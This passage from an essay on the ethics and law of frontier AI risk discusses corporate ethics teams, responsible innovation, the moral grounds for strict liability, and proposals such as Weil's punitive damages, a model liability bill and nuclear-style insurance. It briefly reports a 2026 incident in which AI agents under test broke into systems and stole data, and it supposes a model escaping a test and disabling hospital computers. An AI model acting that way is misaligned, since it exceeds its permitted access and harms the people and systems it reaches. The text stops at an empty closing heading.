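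Ethics staff inside companies depend on the people whose plans they question. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics for a 2023 study. The interviewees described trying to get attention for ethics in organisations built around product launches, and losing contacts and progress whenever their company reorganised. Those who raised concerns often did so at personal risk. In December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper about large language models. Microsoft dismissed one of its ethics teams in 2023 but kept its central office for responsible AI. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026 and moved its members to other work. Later that year it dismissed three safety researchers, and the company and the researchers disagree about the reasons.

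An ethics team isn't much of a check on executives if they can dissolve it at any time, though a company can have good reasons to reorganise one, such as putting its members closer to the engineers.

AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own rules, and changed some of the rules. This was a response to public views, on a small scale. Participants could help decide how a chatbot should handle a political question, but OpenAI didn't ask them whether to build systems that might lead to human extinction. Even if it had, so small a group could hardly have consented on behalf of everyone else.

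### When the answer might be no

Many critics find RRI too vague to guide anyone. Its founders Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues conceded part of this early on, writing in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that responsible innovation "lacks definition and clarity, both in concept and practice". Lucien von Schomberg and Blok (2023), in *It takes two to tango*, attribute part of the problem to an attempt to serve private and public interests at once. An AI company that releases a model quickly may serve its customers and investors while endangering everybody else, and telling it to be "responsive" doesn't settle whose interests should come first.

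Some supporters regard the vagueness as a strength because it lets people adapt the idea to new fields. That is reasonable at the start, since a funder of potato research shouldn't use the same questions as a funder of AI. But vagueness becomes a problem once a company claims to have followed RRI, because nobody can check a claim that has no definite content. The Commission's keys avoided this problem because they were easy to measure, but the things they measured were often irrelevant. A better way to make the four tasks checkable would be to ask a developer to name the dangers it considered, the people it consulted and the decisions it changed.

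RRI has also mostly reached publicly funded researchers. *Creative tensions*, a study of research and development in private companies by Sonck, Asveld and colleagues, reports that mutual responsiveness has "little empirical data" behind it. Companies have secrets to protect and rivals to beat, so they can't discuss their plans as freely as universities can. Frontier developers do some of the same work as RRI under other names. Their safety frameworks cover anticipation fairly well, but the developers wrote them with little public involvement.

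RRI's most serious weakness in dealing with extinction risk is that it usually gives nobody the power to stop a project. Supporters could answer that it was never meant to work as a veto. Fisher's students got scientists to talk openly partly because they couldn't shut anything down, and most projects need improving rather than stopping. This answer is persuasive for projects involving solvents or potatoes. But if redesign can't reduce the danger to an acceptable level, the technology shouldn't be built, and a process that can only improve the design can't prevent that. SPICE had a gate because its funder imposed one. A legislature would have to impose one on a frontier developer, which is roughly the binding option that the Commission rejected.

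Suppose a developer does far more than any has done so far. It spends a year studying what could go wrong, gives its critics access to its laboratories, consults panels of citizens in fifty countries and changes the model several times in response. Afterwards it still believes that training the next model carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone, and it goes ahead with the training.

This developer has met some of its duties, since it has tried to find out about the danger and to tell people what it knows. But a surgeon who studies the scans, asks her colleagues and explains everything to the family still mustn't perform an operation that is more likely to kill the patient than to help him. The developer likewise still has a duty not to impose an unreasonable risk, and consultation makes the risk smaller only if the developer acts on what it hears. Consulting people can even leave it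 with less of an excuse, because if most of the panels said no, it can't claim afterwards that it didn't know they objected.

Following the process may still be evidence of good faith, depending on what people have given up as a result. The SPICE team gave up an experiment that many of its members wanted to do. A developer can offer similar evidence if it has delayed a profitable release or abandoned a line of research because of what outsiders said. If years of reports and panels have never changed any of a developer's important decisions, outsiders have little reason to believe that the next panel will.

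## Moral grounds for strict liability

A developer could consult the public, run every test and take every reasonable precaution, and still release a model that hurts people. Under the law of negligence, those people would have to bear their own losses because the developer wasn't careless, whereas strict liability would require the developer to pay. Courts and philosophers were arguing about whether it is fair to make a careful party pay long before anyone built an AI model, mostly in cases about reservoirs, explosives and ships.

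### The burst reservoir

In *Rylands v Fletcher*, the owners of a Lancashire cotton mill hired engineers and contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through an old mine shaft under their land and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The builders were negligent, but because they were independent contractors, the law did not hold the mill owners liable for their mistakes. The mine owner still won, first in 1866 and then in the House of Lords in 1868. One judge, Colin Blackburn, reasoned that the mill owners had brought onto their land something that would "naturally do mischief if it escape". George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) points out that water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace would also do mischief if they escaped.

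American law treats blasting in a similar way. A company whose explosives crack the walls of nearby houses must pay the owners even if it took the utmost care. But it doesn't have to pay for every consequence. When an irrigation company's blasting frightened mother mink on a Utah farm into killing 230 of their young, the state's supreme court ruled that the company was not liable, because nobody could have been expected to foresee this.

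In a negligence case, a court must decide which precautions the defendant should have taken. Judge Learned Hand proposed a cost-benefit test for this in 1947. A person who omits a precaution is negligent when B is less than P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

Suppose a stronger wall would remove a 1 per cent chance that a reservoir will burst and do $2 million of damage to a mine. The expected loss is $20,000. If the wall costs $10,000, the reservoir's owner is negligent if he doesn't build it, and must pay for the damage if the reservoir bursts. If the wall costs $30,000, he isn't negligent, and the mine's owner bears any loss.

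Under strict liability the reservoir owner pays the $2 million in both cases. He still has no financial reason to build the $30,000 wall, which would save him only $20,000 on average. So in this example the two rules lead to the same precautions and differ only in who bears the loss from an accident that was not worth preventing. The mine owner could fairly ask why he should lose $2 million so that his neighbour can save $30,000.

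### Risks that go only one way

Fletcher bases strict liability on a right to equal security. People who drive normally or keep ordinary pets expose one another to roughly the same danger, so they have no complaint about the risk. But someone who imposes a nonreciprocal risk, one greater than the risk others impose on him, leaves them less secure than he is. If someone is injured as a result, he owes compensation.

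This explains some otherwise puzzling rules. Under the American rules Fletcher describes, a pilot who crashes into a house is strictly liable, but a pilot who collides with another plane is liable only if he was negligent. Pilots endanger one another, but people at home don't endanger planes. Fletcher accepts that society may need some people to bear unequal risks, such as those from flying. Compensation then takes the place of the equal security they have lost.

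It can be hard to decide whose risks to compare. Fletcher thinks the mine owner would have had no claim if the reservoir had stood in textile country, among many other mills and reservoirs. But the reservoir was in Lancashire, which was textile country. The mill imposed a nonreciprocal risk on the mine, yet that risk looks much more ordinary if we compare the mill with others in the county.

Equality of risk doesn't require compensation either. Keating (2025), in *Reasonableness and Risk*, contrasts *Rylands* with *Losee v Buchanan*, an 1873 New York case about an exploding steam boiler, in which the court reasoned that people exposed to extra risk are compensated by their freedom to impose similar risks on others. That would make everyone equal but less safe. The freedom would also be of little use to most people endangered by AI, who don't want to train a dangerous model and couldn't afford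 to. Fletcher's principle is more attractive partly because it calls for the greatest security that everyone can share, as well as equal security.

Heidi Hurd, in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law* (2003), admires Fletcher's theory but thinks it fails. Suppose a neighbour brings home an ocelot, a wildcat. If the wrong is taking an unfair share of security, he commits it as soon as the animal arrives. He gains nothing more when it escapes and mauls a child. Hurd concludes that, on Fletcher's reasoning, people "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms".

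Hurd also doubts that anyone can compare risks in a principled way. An ocelot, for example, might belong in the same category as a heavy safe hanging over the pavement, because both threaten people from above. Insurers compare unlike dangers by estimating how often each injures people, but Hurd would reply that their categories depend on what data they have. This makes close cases difficult, but it is less of a problem when the risks are very different, as with storing dynamite and keeping goldfish.

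Her point about taxation is harder to answer. Hurd herself accepts the maxim "No harm, no foul", by which someone who takes a bad risk may be culpable but wrongs nobody unless the risk causes harm. Fletcher's defenders could borrow part of her view and say that unequal risk determines who should pay and the injury determines what they owe. This theory is reasonable, but it needs a separate explanation of why people should pay for injuries they cause without fault.

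### Keeping the gains and owning the results

Richard Epstein offered a moral explanation of strict liability in the 1970s. As Aatif Abbas summarises it in *Corporations Choose Differently*, people act for their own benefit, so if an action harms someone else, we should treat the harm as if it had fallen on the person who acted. If the mill owners' reservoir had flooded their own mill, they would have borne the loss. It would be odd if they were better off because the water went next door. A defendant who can escape liability by showing that he was careful keeps the benefits of his actions while he "imposes their costs upon a stranger".

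The argument is most persuasive when the defendant gains directly from the damage. In *Vincent v Lake Erie*, a Minnesota case from 1910, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a two-day storm and did $500 of damage to the dock. Putting to sea would have been foolhardy, and the court accepted that staying was reasonable. It still made the shipowner pay, because the owner had saved the ship by letting it damage someone else's dock.

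In other cases strangers share the gains. A vaccine protects people who never buy it, because fewer of those around them fall ill. A maker that has to pay for every injury but can't charge these people for their protection bears a larger share of the costs than of the benefits. Epstein's principle therefore has to allow for what strangers gain, although a small share of a general benefit would hardly justify leaving one of them with a ruinous loss.

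Another objection, from Stephen Perry, is that accidents usually result from two activities together. The flood needed both a mine and a reservoir, so the principle that people should bear the costs of their own activities doesn't determine who should pay for it. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, answers that the law already assigns accidents to activities without finding fault. Employers, for example, pay for injuries that arise in the course of employment. Flooding is likewise a typical danger of storing a lot of water. Deciding which dangers are typical takes judgment, but it doesn't require finding that anyone was careless.

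In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance* (1998), Tony Honoré observes that a business manager gets credit when the market happens to move in her favour, and discredit when things go badly through no fault of hers. He calls this outcome responsibility. He thinks we should welcome it, because a person's history consists largely of what she has achieved and failed to achieve. If we disowned every result that depended on luck, we would have to disown most of our successes too.

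This explains why the person who caused an accident is responsible for it, but not why that person should pay compensation. A footballer who misses an open goal gets the blame, but he doesn't owe the fans their ticket money. Honoré accepts that people can be responsible without being legally liable. For businesses he adds the principle, which Keating quotes, that whoever receives the income if a venture does well normally also bears the loss if it does badly. A company that would keep all the profits from a lucky discovery therefore has a weak case for treating its accidents as other people's bad luck.

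### Harming without repairing

Keating thinks negligence and strict liability concern different wrongs. The wrong in negligence is acting carelessly, while the wrong in strict liability is what he calls "harming without repairing". A careful blaster does nothing wrong by blasting, but he does wrong if he damages a house and leaves the owner to repair it.

Keating doesn't think the law should apply strict liability to everyone. When two people who rarely endanger anyone have an accident, it just moves a crushing loss from one unlucky person to the other. But organised businesses repeat the same activity so often that accidents become predictable. Keating's example is Coca-Cola bottles, a few of which are sure to burst. If a company sold ten million bottles and five of them injured people, at a cost of $40,000 each, it could cover the total by charging two cents more per bottle. Without liability,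 the five injured people would bear those losses so that everyone else could save two cents a bottle.

Spreading the cost also makes luck matter less. Keating uses the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's story of two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at a shoe sale in a shop window. Fortune drives on safely. Fate hits a motorcyclist, who will need a wheelchair for life and sues for $5 million. Fate was negligent, but so is nearly every driver. A 1970 US government study found that even good drivers in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes. Keating argues that dividing the cost among everyone who creates similar risks is fairer than ruining the one whose mistake hurt somebody, and that the same reasoning applies to accidents nobody could reasonably have prevented.

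Judges seem to find this kind of reasoning attractive. In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, Keating (1997) cites James Henderson's study of American product liability opinions, which found that judges appealed to fairness more often than to efficiency but had more trouble explaining why fairness supported a particular result. Keating's account supplies a reason, but it works best when accidents are frequent, fairly small and independent. Adding two cents to the price of each bottle would not cover the losses if all ten million burst on the same day.

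### Choosing a technology that will hurt someone

In 2011 an earthquake in Oklahoma shook Sandra Ladra's house, and falling rocks injured her legs so badly that she needed a knee replacement. She sued several energy companies operating nearby. Scientists have linked such earthquakes to the wastewater that oil and gas companies pump underground, and even careful companies can't eliminate the risk.

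Abbas argues that a company in this position, unlike most individuals, has chosen to adopt a new technology for profit, knowing that some people will probably get hurt whatever precautions it takes. Investors commonly judge a project by its Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above that of safe government bonds, divided by how much the return varies. Suppose bonds pay 2 per cent and a company is considering drilling on land surrounded by its own buildings, where it would have to pay for any earthquake damage itself. It expects a return of 8 per cent with a variability of 6, so the ratio is (8 − 2) / 6, or 1, and it decides not to drill.

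If other people own the surrounding buildings and the company is liable only for negligence, the same project returns 10 per cent with a variability of 4. The ratio doubles to 2, so the company drills. The earthquakes are no less likely, but the neighbours now bear some of the cost and risk without receiving any of the profit. Strict liability would bring the ratio back to 1. Abbas concludes that a company uses its neighbours as a mere means to its profit if it refuses to compensate them.

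Many critics of strict liability think people should pay only for harm they chose, and this argument partly answers their objection. But Abbas sets aside harms that nobody could have foreseen, and the argument applies less well to a university or charity that takes the same risk without seeking profit. It also assumes the company knows that harm will happen, which is easier to show for thousands of car batteries than for a single experiment with a small chance of disaster.

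Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage useful inventions. Abbas replies that if a product benefits society more than it harms it, customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the compensation. This is persuasive for oil, since the people who burn it receive most of the benefit. It is less persuasive for products that mainly help people who don't buy them, although Abbas suggests that governments could subsidise those.

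### Doing less of something dangerous

The economist Steven Shavell defends strict liability without relying on fairness. A company can avoid liability for negligence by taking due care each time it acts, so it has no reason to consider how often it acts. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives the example of a careful driver who goes out on a whim. Each extra mile adds a little to the danger for pedestrians, however well he drives.

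Suppose a quarry earns $10,000 from its first blast of the month and $1,000 less from each later one. Even with every reasonable precaution, each blast does $3,500 of damage on average. Under negligence the quarry doesn't pay for this damage, so it sets off ten blasts, the last of which earns $1,000. Under strict liability it stops after seven, because the eighth would earn only $3,000. The three blasts it gives up would have earned $6,000 and done $10,500 of damage.

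Strict liability can remove potential victims' reason to limit their own activity. If drivers must pay for every accident in which the pedestrian was careful, pedestrians have no reason to walk less. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on each side's care and the harm done can give both sides the right incentives, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is better when it matters more that injurers cut back than that victims do. Blasting is plainly such a case, since we wouldn't want people to move house so that a quarry pays less in damages.

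Shavell's argument explains why companies should expect to pay, but it doesn't show that victims are entitled to the money. If the quarry paid the same amount to the government as a fine, it would have the same reason to blast less. Shavell also assumes that lawsuits cost nothing, which favours strict liability if that rule leads to more claims.

### Whether it is fair to charge someone who took care

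Ernest Weinrib, Arthur Ripstein, Stephen Perry and Jules Coleman all reject general strict liability. Abbas sets out the argument they share. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had some choice or control over it. Someone who takes reasonable precautions has not chosen to harm anyone, and we can't fairly ask for more than reasonable care. If a quarry blasts with reasonable care and a hidden fault in the rock still carries the shock to a distant house, the damage is bad luck, like a lightning strike.

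Weinrib adds that private law connects one person who did wrong to one person who suffered from it, so a scheme for spreading losses over a whole industry belongs to some other part of government. Ripstein asks why, if luck is unfair, such a scheme should compensate people for industrial accidents and not for lightning. Keating replies that people have reason to resent a company that damages their homes for its own purposes and leaves them to pay, but no reason to resent a storm.

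Keating restated his case in 2025 with three considerations: the defendant's own action did the damage, the damage is bad for the victim, and a defendant that does not repair it sacrifices the victim's interests to its own. The first two are also true of someone who has a heart attack and falls on a stranger's foot, if a fall counts as an action. The argument therefore seems to depend mainly on the third, which applies to the shipowner who saved his ship and to businesses that impose risks for profit.

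Sandy Steel, in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk* (2025), strengthens this reply by comparing the dock owner's loss with the ordinary duty to help. Hardly anyone thinks this duty requires us to give up $500 of our own property to save a stranger's commercial property. But without a right to compensation, the dock owner would have to do just that. Steel also notes that the complaint about lack of choice is weaker when the risk is a known part of an activity the defendant chose. A quarry company, unlike the householder, can decide whether it uses explosives.

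Another criticism is that Keating asks too little of companies. In *Tort Law without Interpersonal Justice* (2025), Diego Papayannis says that on Keating's account, damaging someone's property is like eating in a restaurant, which is acceptable as long as you pay the bill. He thinks a company that harms someone has broken a duty not to harm, even if it could not have avoided the harm at a reasonable cost. A good reason to take a risk need not be a good reason to cause the harm. In the film *The Deer Hunter*, a prisoner has a good reason to risk killing himself at Russian roulette, because it is his only chance of escape, but he has no reason to kill himself.

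Keating denies that he treats compensation as a price. In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement*, a New York case from 1970, a plant's dust spread over neighbouring land even though the company had installed the best equipment available. Existing law required the court to order the company to stop, which would have meant closing the plant. The court changed the rule and ordered the company to pay instead. Keating thinks calling this the enforcement of a duty to do no harm is misleading, since the court knowingly let the harm continue. But he says strict liability demands more than negligence, because a company must take every reasonable precaution and then pay for the harm it couldn't prevent.

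Keating is probably right about the dust, a nuisance that money can largely make up for. Papayannis's view seems better when somebody dies, because a blasting company doesn't make a passer-by's death acceptable by paying her family.

### A product that has harmed nobody

A maker whose product has hurt no one doesn't yet owe anyone compensation. Zipursky notes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that tort law imposes no liability even on a negligent driver if he is lucky enough to injure nobody. Honoré's argument applies to compensation only once there is a bad result for the maker to take responsibility for.

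Fletcher's principle, as Hurd interprets it, is the only one of these grounds that would make such a maker pay now. Hurd counts this against the principle, but it would be useful for a danger as great as extinction, because a government could collect payment only before the disaster. The maker would be paying for having taken more than its share of security. Payment would not make an unreasonable risk reasonable, just as a tax on keeping ocelots would not entitle owners to leave the enclosure open.

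The arguments of Epstein, Keating and Abbas require payment only after harm, but they imply a duty beforehand. A company that accepts that it must pay for any damage should make sure it can, by buying insurance or setting money aside. Otherwise it risks leaving its neighbours with losses it can't cover. Keating treats paying for the harm as a condition of carrying on the activity rightfully. A company that knows it could never pay can't meet this condition, and nobody could meet it after human extinction. On this reading, his argument is a reason not to take the risk at all.

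Shavell's argument is only about what companies do before an accident, but it depends on their expecting to pay afterwards, so it fails for accidents that would cause extinction. Strict liability might still make a frontier developer more careful about smaller accidents, and some of those precautions could also help prevent a much larger one.

All these grounds apply to whoever runs a dangerous activity, even if someone else made the dangerous thing. In *Rylands* the contractors built the reservoir, but the mill owners had to pay because they kept it for their own purposes. A frontier developer that trains a model and sells access to it is both maker and operator. If it gave the model to another company and kept no share of the profits, Epstein's argument would apply mainly to the new operator.

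### Paying without being to blame

Strict liability doesn't imply that the person who pays deserves blame. Steel explains that blaming is an act or an attitude, whereas being liable to compensate someone is neither. A court can order a careful blaster to pay for a broken window without criticising how he did his work.

Strict liability is harder to defend in criminal law than in civil law, because a conviction condemns people as well as costing them money. Keating cites T. M. Scanlon's example of a law that punishes anyone who sells contaminated milk, including a shopkeeper who could not have known it was contaminated. Such a law may protect children, but making the shopkeeper pay for their treatment is much easier to justify than treating him as a criminal.

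A company that causes harm becomes blameworthy if it refuses to pay, because on Keating's view the wrong is the refusal. Paying does not excuse anything else the company did. If a blasting company hid a report that its charges were too strong, and a blast broke its neighbours' windows, it owes them new windows, just as a careful company would. It also deserves blame for hiding the report.

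## Strict liability applied to frontier AI

American courts make even a careful blasting company pay for the neighbours' windows it breaks, because they class blasting as an abnormally dangerous activity ("ultrahazardous" in older cases). If courts put frontier AI in the same class, anyone harmed by a model would have to prove only that the model caused the harm, not that its developer was careless.

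### Whether training or releasing a model qualifies

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. Under its current test, an activity is subject to strict liability if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Blasting meets both conditions. Driving kills people even when drivers are careful, but it fails the second condition because nearly everyone drives. Many courts still use an older list of six factors, one of which is the activity's value to the community, so a developer could also argue that its models might help cure diseases.

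*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) bases its case for strict liability on developers' own statements that models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. If so, some of the risk remains however careful the developer is. Porcaro adds that under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research.

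Courts have rejected strict liability where the problem was carelessness. In 1979 a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical to recover the clean-up cost of nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner ruled in 1990 that shipping the chemical was not abnormally dangerous. He reasoned that it had leaked because somebody had failed to maintain the car properly, not because it had corroded the car, and that negligence law deals adequately with such failures.

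The same question arises over the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If that is right, better care would have prevented the attack, which makes it look like the spill from Posner's tank car. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI argued that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That argument may help OpenAI against a charge of unusual carelessness, but it would work against the company in a strict liability case. If even careful laboratories lose control of their agents, the risk remains despite reasonable care, as the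 first condition requires.

The intrusion would be a poor test case for strict liability because the agents stole data and injured nobody. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, though he thinks they might extend the doctrine. They would not have to extend it as far if a model had helped someone make a virus or had shut down a power station.

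The second condition, that the activity not be in common usage, is easier to meet for training than for release. Only a few companies train frontier models, but many people use them. The American Law Institute's commentary treats transmitting electricity as common even though few companies do it, because the wires run everywhere and nearly everyone is connected to them. A developer could make the same argument about a popular chatbot, but hardly about a model still in training, which has no customers yet.

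American courts have refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to gun makers, reasoning that the danger comes from using guns, not from making them. A developer that sells access to a model or gives away its weights could make the same argument when a customer misuses it. The argument is weaker when the developer runs the model itself, as OpenAI did in July. The activity most like blasting is therefore probably running a very capable model that can act on its own, whether in a test or as a service. Judges might be reluctant to extend the doctrine beyond that without a statute.

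### Weil's proposal

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil published the best-known proposal for using liability against AI catastrophes. He starts from two gaps in American law.

A plaintiff suing for negligence must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. With advanced AI, there may be no known precaution, and courts do not count "don't build it" as a reasonable one. Weil would fill this gap with strict liability, which judges could adopt on their own under the test above.

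The other gap is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a company worth $200 billion causes $2 trillion of damage, it loses at most $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the rest. If the disaster destroys the legal system, no court can make the company pay anything. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI comes from these kinds of disasters.

Compulsory insurance would help with disasters that are large but still insurable. Weil suggests that legislators require developers to buy cover before they train or deploy a powerful model, with more cover required for more dangerous capabilities. Even if a developer's executives underestimated the danger, they would still have to convince an insurer with its own money at stake.

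For disasters too large for any insurer to cover, Weil turns to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Suppose a model escapes from a test and disables a hospital's computers, and several patients die. Investigators find that the same flaw could have let the model spread beyond anyone's control. The developer would compensate the families and also pay punitive damages for having risked that much worse disaster. Weil describes this as pulling the liability forward, because no one could collect it after the larger disaster.

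#### An award of $800 billion

Suppose the flaw carried a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. American government agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million, so the expected loss is:

1/1,000,000 × 8 billion lives × $10 million = $80 billion

To make the developer take the whole risk into account, the law has to make it expect to pay $80 billion. But it pays only if the flaw causes a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. If the chance of that was 10 per cent, the award has to be ten times as large:

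$80 billion ÷ 0.10 = $800 billion

Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, so the award would take eight years of profits at that rate. Insurance would not cover the difference, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion of capital in 2024 and need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too.

Liability deters a company less when the award would exceed what it can pay. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing $80 billion in harm but would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion. Its expected liability is $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend $6 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $8 billion in expected harm.

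One in a million is also a low estimate of the risk by the standards of this debate. At 1 per cent, the expected loss would be $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year, and the award would be $8,000 trillion. A court would have no reliable way to choose between such estimates. If the jury believed an expert who put the risk at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award would rise from $800 billion to $8 trillion.

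Weil could reply that the threat of bankruptcy still gives developers a stronger incentive than they have now, and that a company that can't afford to cover its risks should not take them. This is a fair answer, but it makes liability close to a ban. If the law required full insurance, nobody could train a model with even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Some people would welcome that, but a legislature that wants a ban could pass one directly.

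#### What the law would have to change

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks courts have the power to change both rules but legislators are more likely to do so. Unlike courts, legislators can also announce a rule before the first accident, without waiting for a case.

The United States Constitution is harder to change. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the hospital's patients and their families received $1 billion, that ratio would limit the punitive award to about $9 billion. Four years later, in *Philip Morris v Williams*, the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case. An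 award for endangering eight billion strangers would have to get round that ruling.

Weil also accepts that his scheme depends on small accidents happening first. A developer might fix whatever causes embarrassing accidents without reducing the greater danger. Weil would therefore make the award largest where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. This is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate another quantity.

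### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for harm that reaches any of four thresholds:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
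- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of damage to property.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months, and a developer can't split them up by model. The bill covers general-purpose models capable of such harm from developers that have done a training run of more than 10^26 operations. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, for example because one modified another's, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost afterwards. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if a third party had altered the model. Developers also could not defend themselves by arguing that their model had acted on its own.

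Hospitals, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users would owe nothing under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, by contrast, the mill owners were held liable for a reservoir that other people had built for them. The Future of Life Institute defends the bill's exemption by arguing that developers use contracts to pass liability to businesses that can do little to test or safeguard the models. That argument is stronger for a hospital that relies on a model than for a large bank that runs thousands of agents for its own profit and ignores signs that they are misbehaving.

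#### Dangerous only when disaster follows

The accompanying summary, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes frontier AI development as an ultrahazardous activity, "but only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". This can't be right as a description of danger, since Russian roulette is dangerous even when the chamber turns out to be empty. Likewise, if two developers train identical models and only one model kills someone, the developers' activities were equally dangerous.

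The bill's text is more careful. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, then lets victims claim only for catastrophic harm. That is coherent, but the limit needs a defence. If an accident kills 100 people, all their families can claim under the bill without proving negligence or a defect, but if it kills 99, the families have no claim under the bill and must prove one or the other. The Future of Life Institute points out that victims need evidence that only the developers have, but this doesn't justify the limit, because it is equally true when 99 people die.

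The thresholds weaken the bill as a protection against extinction, though a defender could say that they keep everyday disputes about chatbots out of the courts and make the bill easier to pass. On Weil's approach, small accidents matter because courts can act on them before a catastrophe, but the bill excludes most of them. The Hugging Face intrusion would be covered only if a judge considered it a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill also doesn't require insurance, so a developer that caused a catastrophe could go bankrupt and leave most victims unpaid.

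### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, objects to the cost of insurance. Insurers can price car accidents because they have millions of past claims to study. They have no such record for AI catastrophes, and they charge more when they can't tell how large a risk is. A developer might therefore pay $400 million to cover an expected loss of $100 million, and its customers would pay more or lose a useful product. Some insurers may not offer cover at any price. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from companies' policies.

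Part of the answer is that the public already bears the burden of this uncertainty. A premium would shift that burden to the developer, who is better able to reduce the uncertainty. In this example, the developer could save up to $300 million a year by producing good evidence that its models are as safe as it believes. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers document their safety measures much more fully, drawing on liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. An insurer would need records like these to set a fair premium. The objection still holds against requiring unlimited cover, because nobody would sell it.

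Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, recommends that frontier developers have strict liability for catastrophic accidents, up to a cap, with compulsory insurance. The proposal is based on the American rules for nuclear power. The owner of a nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor. Liability stops at a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that.

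The cap answers Geistfeld's objection by limiting how much insurers can lose. Sharing the cost also gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, the American nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. AI companies in a similar pool would have the same incentive, because each would help pay for a careless competitor's accidents.

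A cap on liability leaves the largest losses with the public, but removing the cap doesn't ensure that the company responsible can pay them. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. The operator of the Fukushima plant was required to carry 120 billion yen of cover. Since the 2011 disaster it has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, over eighty times that amount, and it could do so only because the state kept it in business.

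Nuclear law is also a doubtful precedent for holding makers liable. At Fukushima the operator alone was liable, and General Electric, which had designed some of the reactors, owed the victims nothing. Legislators wanted one clearly identified company to carry the insurance, and they chose the plant's operator. Trout can apply the precedent to frontier developers because they usually run their own models, but it fits badly once a developer has given away the weights and others run the model.

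For losses that no insurer could cover, Trout would have the government act as insurer and charge each developer a fee based on its risk, as estimated by a panel of experts. He prefers this to Weil's punitive damages. In the example above, the developer would pay $80 billion in advance instead of facing a 10 per cent chance of owing $800 billion. The average payment is the same, but the fee doesn't depend on an accident, a lawsuit or a jury's anger. Few companies could pay $80 billion either. But if a developer could show that the risk was one in a billion, the fee would fall to $80 million, which gives it a strong reason to look for ways to show that. The experts would be guessing, and their guesses about AI differ enormously. Witnesses in Weil's trial would also be guessing and disagreeing, and they would be testifying after a frightening accident.

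### Negligence or regulation instead

Some lawyers would rather improve negligence law. Bryan Choi favours it because it focuses on how the people who build AI systems behave. A court that asks whether OpenAI should have closed a message board after an outage helps establish what the next developer must do, whereas a court applying strict liability doesn't need to ask that question. But negligence claims are difficult because victims can rarely see what happened inside a laboratory, and because no adequate precaution yet exists for some dangers. Legislators don't have to choose between the two approaches, since the Future of Life Institute's bill would leave negligence claims in place.

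Other critics prefer regulation, because a regulator can stop a dangerous project before it hurts anyone. Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than officials do, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or might never be sued. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, but they could not pay for the worst disasters and might never be sued for the harm they cause. Shavell thought that society should often use both approaches, and that seems right here, with regulators handling the dangers that would bankrupt a company.

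### The law in December 2026

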